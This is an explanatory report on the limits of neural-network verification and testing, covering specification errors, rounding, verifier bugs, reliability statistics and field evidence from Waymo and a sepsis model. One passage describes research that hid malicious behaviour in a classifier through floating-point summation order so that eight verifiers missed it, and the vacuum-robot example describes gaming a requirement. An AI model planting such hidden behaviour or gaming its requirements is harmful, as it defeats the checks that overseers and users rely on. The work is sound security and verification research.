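The limits are so small partly because of how the benchmark describes the movement. A single number can describe a shift along one axis, but the benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each of the 5,376 pixel values takes during the shift, then lets them all vary separately within those ranges. The verifier therefore has to cover many images that no camera position could produce. A longer shift widens the ranges, especially at the edges of objects, and the property may become false even if the network labels every real view correctly.

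Widening φ can also make ψ impossible to meet. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may be unable to list every relevant feature of the traffic, let alone everything other drivers might do. If the engineers allow for any behaviour at all, the verifier will report crashes that no car could avoid and others that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues warn that so many spurious reports would make verification useless.

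Seshia and colleagues propose working out which assumptions the car's design relies on, and choosing ones that the car can check as it drives. For example, if a proof assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than a certain rate, the car can measure the braking and respond when it exceeds the limit. Ideally the proof would assume as little as possible, but engineers may have to accept a stronger assumption because it is easier to monitor. By 2017, they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. Monitoring also requires a sensor for the relevant quantity, and estimating in advance how often φ will fail still requires testing.

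A sensible requirement can become harmful when the assumption φ is false. Suppose a car must brake hard for every obstacle its radar reports, and the proof assumes that the radar reports only real obstacles. If a metal sign produces a false reading on a motorway, the car meets the requirement by braking hard, and the driver behind may run into it.

### The wrong requirement

A requirement can also be wrong even when every assumption holds. Russell and colleagues use an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its dirt container, so it dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, over and over. If the container holds 50 grams, the robot can collect a kilogram in 20 rounds and leave the floor as dirty as before. A proof that it collects at least a kilogram an hour would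 still be correct. Russell and colleagues conclude that the requirement should be about how clean the floor is.

Requirements can also be too strict. Katz and colleagues found that 35 collision-avoidance networks violated one property, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. Such an error wastes engineers' time, but the counterexamples alert them to it. When a requirement is too weak, as with the vacuum cleaner, the verifier reports success, so nobody has a reason to look further.

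These mistakes are common in ordinary software too, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Russell and colleagues argue that verifying the specification itself can't remove the problem. A proof that ψ leads to desirable behaviour would need a separate mathematical definition of "desirable", and there isn't one. Engineers can prove that one formal requirement follows from another, but at some point a person has to judge whether the requirement is the right one, so verification can't replace validation.

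### Defining a pedestrian

Engineers can at least measure how clean the floor is. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. It would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a person, and if engineers could write that down, they would have little need to train a network.

Local robustness avoids the difficulty because it requires only that similar images get the same label. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call such properties geometric because they depend on distances between inputs rather than on what the inputs mean. But φ is still incomplete, since a new photograph of a pedestrian may not fall within the small region around any training image.

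Defining a pedestrian is one of five challenges that Seshia and colleagues identify for "Verified AI", their term for AI systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematical requirements. They suggest a remedy for each challenge.

| Challenge | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Modelling surroundings that engineers know only in part, including people | Find the assumptions the system relies on, monitor them in use, and gather data to improve the model |
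| Specifying what a learned component should do | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and infer approximate requirements for the component |
| Modelling a system that learns, and may continue to learn in use | Use simpler mathematical models that keep track of uncertainty, and learners that explain their predictions |
| Training, testing and verifying at a realistic scale | Generate random test data within formal limits, and measure how well the system meets a requirement as well as whether it does |
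| Designing a system to be correct from the start | Build components from specifications and examples, and combine checks during design with checks in use |

For the car, specifying the whole system means requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Engineers can use this property to work out what the neural network has to do, even though the property doesn't refer to networks or pedestrians. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A half-second reaction time adds another 10 metres. To stop 2 metres short of a stationary object, the car must therefore detect it from at least 37 metres away, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

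The distinction between a person and a postbox matters again once objects can move, because a person may step into the road. The property is also hard to check. Seshia and colleagues note that the car must use its own sensors to check whether it is keeping its distance, so if the camera misses someone in dark clothing, the car may record no violation. In a simulation, engineers know where every object is and can check the distance without the camera, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated images are. Specifying the whole system is therefore an improvement, but it moves part of the problem from ψ into φ.

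### Sentences as boxes of numbers

Meaning is just as hard to specify for text. One aim of safeNLP, the benchmark of reworded sentences from the 2026 competition, is to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human, so that it can answer truthfully. For each sentence, a language model called Sentence-BERT converts the different versions into numbers, and the proof covers a box built from those numbers.

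A box drawn around different wordings of one sentence can also contain sentences with other meanings. Suppose each sentence became only two numbers, and two versions of "Are you a robot?" became (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1), which might be the sentence "Do you sell robots?" A proof for the box would then guarantee that the classifier gets that sentence wrong. The real lists have 30 numbers, so each box has 2³⁰ corners, or more than a billion, and the reworded sentences take up very little of the space inside.

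Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their account, a complete system turns an object in the world into numbers, passes the numbers through a network, and turns the output back into a decision. The proof covers only the network. In collision avoidance, the numbers already have a physical meaning, but in safeNLP, Sentence-BERT has to convert sentences into numbers. Sentence-BERT is a neural network far larger than the verified classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 units. The proof is useful only to the extent that Sentence-BERT places sentences with the same meaning close together and keeps others apart, and nobody has proved that it does.

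### Exact numbers and rounded ones

So far, the theorem itself has been true. It can also fail to describe the network that runs, because most verifiers treat the network as a calculation with real numbers of unlimited precision. A computer stores each number in a limited space and rounds the result of nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 is followed by 16,777,218, with nothing in between. The order of a sum can therefore change the result:

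(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0  
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

If a computer using the 32-bit floating-point format adds 1 to 16,777,216, it rounds the total back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the network handles at once.

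Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide malicious behaviour in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a unit that calculates one of these sums and makes the network give wrong answers if the result is unexpected. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another version was sensitive to the order of addition. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

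Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the winner of VNN-COMP. Every verifier detected the network that was sensitive to batch size, but none detected the hidden behaviour that depended on 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. All eight also missed a version based on the sum

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω

with 512 ones, where ω is a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. From left to right, the sum is exactly 512. If the computer starts with ω, it loses every 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that calculates from left to right meets no rounding at all, so even careful bounds on rounding errors give it exactly 512 and exclude the 0. This last version never misbehaved in any of the eight combinations of hardware, library and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried, so it is less alarming in practice than the others.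 They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact calculation, and practically sound if they hold for whatever the deployed network might output. A verifier that uses interval bounds can be practically sound if the network's order of operations is fixed and known, and the verifier follows the same order and rounding rules. When the order can vary, they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A developer who needs a proof therefore has good reason to fix the hardware and software before verifying the network.

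### How much rounding matters without an attacker

The networks in that study were sabotaged on purpose, so they do not show how often rounding undermines a proof for an honestly trained network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated this with a program that proves local robustness by a very short calculation. The program finds a number L that limits how fast the lead of the top label can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is m, no change of size up to ε can alter the label as long as

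m > L × ε

With m = 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the right side is 2.4 and the program certifies the image. Other researchers had formally verified this program. It calculates with exact fractions and so avoids rounding, but the network it certifies runs in 32-bit arithmetic, where results are rounded.

Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray found none around ordinary test images at the distances researchers normally use. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40, and the program still certified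 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that got a different label. A similar alteration to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the total. The search may have missed others.

For an honestly trained network, then, rounding seems to be a small risk at ordinary distances. But the certificates look the same whether a network's rounding errors are tiny or enormous, so someone who downloads a network from a stranger cannot use them to tell which kind it has.

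Murray calculates how far rounding could move the lead anywhere within the distance ε, and requires m to exceed L × ε by at least that much. If rounding could reduce the lead in the example by 0.7, the requirement would rise from 2.4 to 3.1 and the program would no longer certify the image. With the best version of the method, the stricter test lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40 to 95.31 per cent on handwritten digits, but from 35.95 to 27.52 per cent on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, drops from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent on the same CIFAR-10 network, even though Murray's comparison undercounts the rounding GPUPoly has to allow for. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither method loses any certified accuracy.

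The method does not yet close the gap completely. Murray's program handles only simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the program that produced these results is separate Python code that nobody has verified. The theory also leaves out the specialised chips and merged operations that many deployed networks rely on.

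Another approach is to verify the network's actual code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that errors in converting between number formats have caused serious accidents in ordinary software, including the loss of a rocket worth 370 million dollars. Their simplest neural-network example is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

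SoftSign(x) = x ÷ (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the function's output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output of about 0.93749994. A proof that relies on the output never falling would not hold for the code.

Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in the programming language C, all with known answers, and gave them to eight general-purpose software verifiers. On average, the tools answered 11 per cent correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The largest networks in the set had only 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved since researchers began including such problems in software-verification competitions, but for now an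 engineer who wants to verify a fairly large network has to use an idealised version of it, because only very small networks can be verified in their real code.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers for neural networks can also give incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues counted these in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, including claims of a violation that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, as did CORA, while nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94 and an early prototype called Agate had 955. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported, which contributed to its poor result.

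A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which anyone can expose by running it through the network. The competition can easily miss a false proof, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, a tool called SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the samples suggest no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results of any kind. Most of those properties may well be true, but SobolBox had not proved them.

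A verifier can also prove a different statement from the one its user intended. Competitors write properties in a format called VNN-LIB, whose original version had no formal grammar, so each tool interpreted the files in its own way. Mistakes were also hard to spot because the files were so long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line formula for local robustness takes about two thousand lines for a single image. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and stricter rules about data types.

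To catch false proofs, researchers build problems whose answers they already know. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 instances with counterexamples, in networks trained so that ordinary attacks would miss them. It revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so a verifier that reported a proof for one probably had a bug. Another benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks.

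The 2026 organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples. In earlier years, they allowed for rounding by accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted range. A property might hold within the range but fail just beyond it, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another received credit for finding a violation. The input must now satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run it through the network with fixed software. If a violation requires an output of zero or less and the result is 0.00005, the tool still receives full points because the difference is within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers no longer use the result to penalise a rival's proof. They acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds numbers, so the answer in the closest cases depends on the machine.

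### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of trusting a verifier, its users could ask for the proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a proof certificate. It is a tree that records every split the verifier made, and at the end of each branch is a short demonstration that no counterexample exists there. The two-unit network from the discussion of proof methods has a branch in which x lies between 0 and 1 and the output is y = x + 0.5. A counterexample to the claim that y is positive would need

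x ≥ 0, y = x + 0.5 and y ≤ 0

Adding these gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. For larger networks, the certificate lists a number to multiply each constraint by before adding them. Finding these numbers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

The checker can therefore be much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the numbers as exact fractions, so that rounding in the verifier cannot produce a false proof. It also shows that when constraints on d variables contradict each other, at most d + 1 of them are needed to prove the contradiction, which keeps the proof for each branch short. But according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units, so even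 a small network may need a very large certificate.

A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature neural network verifier directly, but reports that researchers have built a checker and proved it correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) directly verifies one part of a verifier called VeRAPAk, which divides the input range into pieces. This avoids checking a certificate after every run, but the proof covers a model of the code, which may differ from the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proof certificates as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, so for now most users have to trust the tool.

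Certificates also would not remove the other sources of failure. The formally verified program that certified Murray's 24 misclassified digits calculated with exact fractions, and its conclusions were correct for a network that never rounds.

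## What testing and field trials can establish

A test runs the actual program on hardware, so its results reflect rounding errors and other details that a proof may leave out. But it covers only the inputs tested. ISO (2021) distinguishes two ways of gathering such evidence. Statistical methods measure performance on a specified dataset, and anyone who repeats the measurement should get the same figure. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, so a second team may reach a different conclusion. Field trials, in which people use a new system in the situations it is intended for, are one empirical method.

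Running an X-ray network on 1,000 stored images and counting its errors is a statistical method. An empirical method is to have radiologists work with the network for a month and report whether it helped. The count gives a precise error rate but doesn't show whether radiologists have stopped reading the network's warnings. ISO therefore advises using the two methods together, and acknowledges that even statistical testing often depends on human judgement to choose a relevant dataset.

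### Setting the pass mark in advance

A December 2025 ISO/IEC draft standard on statistical methods goes further. It would require testers to decide before the assessment how large a drop in performance they will accept, and to justify the figure. They would also have to test perturbations separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. The draft sets no thresholds, so a developer could still choose an easy one, but not after seeing the results. By mid-2026, the vote on the draft had closed, but ISO/IEC still listed the standard as under development.

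The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a program meant to transcribe German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is a difficulty inside the domain, while an Austrian speaker is outside it. A change in the mix of speakers also counts as leaving the domain. Suppose the program gets 4 per cent of words wrong for men and 10 per cent for women. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 7 per cent. If four in five speakers are women, it rises to 8.8 per cent, although the rates for men and women are unchanged.

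Some tests compare results on two separate collections of data, such as clear and noisy recordings. Others use pairs of examples that differ only in the feature under test, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the result. Testers can create these pairs automatically, such as by swapping neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors. Because they only check whether the output changes, they don't need the right answers and can run far more tests.

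The draft's suggestion that low uncertainty in a network's predictions indicates robustness is doubtful, because networks often give wrong answers to adversarial examples with high confidence.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

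n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. A system with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the system's failure rate is within the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

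The bound is adequate for modest targets. A tester can show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses by running 30,000 trials without a failure, which may take a computer an afternoon. The bound becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is tiny and each trial takes a long time.

### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators commonly ask that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

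By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a stricter target, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. The average wait for the first failure would be more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

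Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They ask how long a program will continue to run, given that it has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91 per cent chance of running another 100 hours without one, but only a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must therefore first be tested for a billion hours without one.

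Testers usually fix the faults they find, but reliability grows more slowly than testing time. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, it had run for 6,380 units of time and could expect to run for 289 more before the next failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and could expect to run for 1,054 more. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

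Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence by experiment. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and a given pair fails together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would probably not reveal any of that pair's joint failures. Independence does not hold where failures are frequent enough to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make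 mistakes on the same ones. Neural networks probably share failures too, since an image made to fool one network often fools another.

### Miles and deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, its cars must drive

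3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years. If the cars do sometimes kill people, the distance is much greater.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
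| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A bigger difference is easier to detect, so a fleet that causes far fewer injuries than human drivers can demonstrate this in much less than 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human rate is uncertain and changes over time; it has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

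These calculations use only a car's record on the road. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher replies that this is unrealistic, because nobody would build such a car without many precautions, and asks instead how much the driving adds to earlier evidence. Including earlier evidence makes the tests more useful, but it can't replace them. Littlewood and Strigini found that to expect a million hours of operation after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer must essentially have expected a million hours before the tests.

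### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/n rule applies to independent trials, but tests often come in groups that succeed or fail together. Suppose a car's vision network correctly processes 30,000 camera frames, 1,000 from each of 30 drives. If the frames were independent, the rule would put the failure rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. If all the frames from one drive share lighting that the network either can or can't handle, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 1 in 10.

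The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of its encounters in snow and never otherwise, and a tenth of its encounters in use will be in snow. Its true rate in use is 1 in 1,000. After 30,000 faultless encounters in Arizona without snow, the formula gives a limit of 1 in 10,000, and longer faultless testing there would push the limit further below the true rate. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers had no way to use a reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

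An attacker breaks this assumption completely, because attackers choose the inputs that make a system fail.

### Learning more from each test

Engineers can narrow the claim that testing must support by limiting the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. If a shuttle runs only on one campus, in dry weather and below 25 miles per hour, engineers can test it thoroughly in those conditions and need no evidence about motorways or snow. However, the shuttle must detect when it is about to leave its domain, and engineers need to test that ability too.

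Within the domain, testers can choose scenarios so that they don't spend most of their time on empty roads. The ISO/IEC draft describes breaking the domain down into factors such as weather, lighting and type of road. With 5 kinds of weather, 4 of lighting, 10 road layouts and 20 manoeuvres by other drivers, there are 4,000 combinations. Covering every pair of conditions takes at least 200 tests, because each test covers only one of the 200 pairings of layout and manoeuvre. Those tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Testers also need to know how common each scenario is before they can turn the results into a failure rate. Scenarios that nobody listed go untested, so the draft also has engineers use failures in the field to identify new categories of perturbation.

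Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous scenarios without hurting anyone and run many at once. How much time this saves depends partly on how often the system receives input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a one-in-a-billion failure would be about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but a flight controller receives ten or more every second.

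For rare events, testers can make the difficult cases more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and Q(x) its probability in the simulation, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all the failures

where N is the number of simulated encounters. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one encounter in a million, and the car under test then crashes 20 per cent of the time. Ordinary simulation would produce a crash about once in five million encounters. If the tester makes half of 1,000 encounters involve violent braking, there will be about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimate is

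100 × 0.000002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0000002

which is the correct rate of one in five million. A thousand runs have replaced many millions.

The method's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows which encounters are dangerous. If the car also crashes once in 100,000 ordinary encounters, those crashes are 50 times as common as the ones in the estimate, but the 500 ordinary encounters in the simulation will almost certainly contain none. The estimate also depends on P. If drivers brake violently ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate.

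The ISO/IEC draft mentions a related technique, multi-level splitting, which approaches failures in stages. Suppose a tenth of simulated encounters bring two cars within five metres of each other. The tester restarts the simulation many times from those moments, and a tenth of the new runs come within one metre. If a tenth of the runs restarted from there end in a collision, the overall collision rate is one in 1,000 encounters. Both techniques estimate how often a system fails. A search for the worst case can find failures faster, but it can't establish a failure rate without the probability of each failure.

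### From the simulator to the road

Simulation measures a car's safety only in the simulated world, however many miles the car drives. If it drives a billion simulated miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three fatal crashes per billion miles. But the simulator may leave something out, such as the reflection of headlights in a wet road, and more miles in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the crashes this causes. If such reflections occur once in a million real miles and the car crashes fatally in 1 per cent of those cases, the true rate is ten fatal crashes per billion miles, close to the death rate for human drivers.

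Simulators can differ from reality in how sensors respond, how vehicles handle and how other people behave. People are perhaps the hardest to imitate, because they react to the car. A recording of a cyclist shows what the cyclist did when the car braked, but not what would have happened if the car had kept going. Engineers can reduce these differences by recreating recorded encounters and checking that the car behaves in the simulator as it did on the road. This works best for ordinary driving, where there are plenty of recordings. Simulations of fatal crashes matter most but are the hardest to check, because very few such crashes have been recorded.

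Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing, among other methods, but thought uncertainty would remain. They suggested pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change as evidence accumulates.

### A sepsis alarm in a hospital

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, needs quick treatment. Epic, a company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplied a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The validation was external because the developer did not choose the patients.

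Epic had reported that its model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it between 76 and 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. At a commonly used threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and only 843 of those alerts (12 per cent) were correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given antibiotics in good time.

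Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Changing the alert threshold would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it would not change the 63 per cent figure. The study covered one hospital, and the share of correct alerts would differ elsewhere even if the model worked equally well. In a hospital where 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, rather than Michigan's 7, only about 4 per cent of alerts would be correct.

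A later study suggests why the developer's figures had looked better. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they used its scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of its inputs reflected what doctors had already begun to do. Such a model can perform very well on stored records yet give doctors little new information. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That may improve the predictions, but each hospital then has a different model, which needs its own validation.

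### A driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the largest record of this kind. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It compares these with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

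| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rates vary far more than Waymo's, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. That baseline is partly an estimate, because Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of human injury crashes and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent.

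Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and makes no such correction for them. Its totals imply about three of these crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, chance could account for any count from one to nine, but even nine would be a reduction of about 84 per cent. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves out cases whose police reports it has not yet obtained.

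Critics object to comparing autonomous cars with average drivers because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for the newest human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90 per cent lower than for the newest cars and 92 per cent lower than for all drivers, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap. No such comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

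A less obvious problem is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all operators of automated cars and found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. In comparable crashes, someone was injured 28 per cent of the time when a driverless car was involved and 66 per cent of the time when people were driving. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the difference. These figures measure how serious crashes are, not how often they occur, but they suggest that injury counts make a driverless fleet look somewhat safer than it is.

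Crash counts avoid that difficulty. Jang cites a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, whereas the two are equally common among human drivers. Abrupt braking could cause some of these collisions, but Jang found no sign of it in the data.

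There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the same city streets, since all of these comparisons show a large difference in Waymo's favor. The results do not extend to other conditions. Analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's own page mentions that its cities have no appreciable snow. Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would show only that the death rate was no higher than about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate.

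### When a result expires

Waymo replaces its software from time to time, so the 271.3 million miles were not all driven by the same system. Strictly, trials of an old version are evidence about the new one only if the changes did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that the only direct way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. Engineers can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but they need to support that argument, for example by repeating earlier tests.

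Waymo's own figures suggest how long it takes to gather evidence on a new version. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. If a new version drove for one month at that pace without a serious-injury crash, the 3/n rule would put its rate at no more than 0.18 per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.21. To show the same for deaths, the version would have to stay in service, unchanged, for about 16 months.

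A test result can become outdated even when the software stays the same. When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, hospitals filled with patients who had unfamiliar symptoms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the share of patients for whom Epic's sepsis model raised an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Doctors could not have used a validation from 2019 to judge how many of those alerts were correct.

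Under the ISO/IEC draft, robustness testing continues until a system is retired. Operators must regularly collect new data from actual use and check the system's performance on it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. When developers move a network to different hardware or lower numerical precision, they should check that it still meets those thresholds. If a network continues to learn in use, they must test each update on both old and new data, because it may improve on recent cases while getting worse on earlier ones.

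## How proof and testing are combined in one safety argument

A proof establishes that a system behaves correctly while its environment assumption φ holds, and field trials can measure how often φ fails. Together they limit how often the system can fail. The chance of a failure in any given hour has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure while φ holds) + P(failure while φ does not hold)
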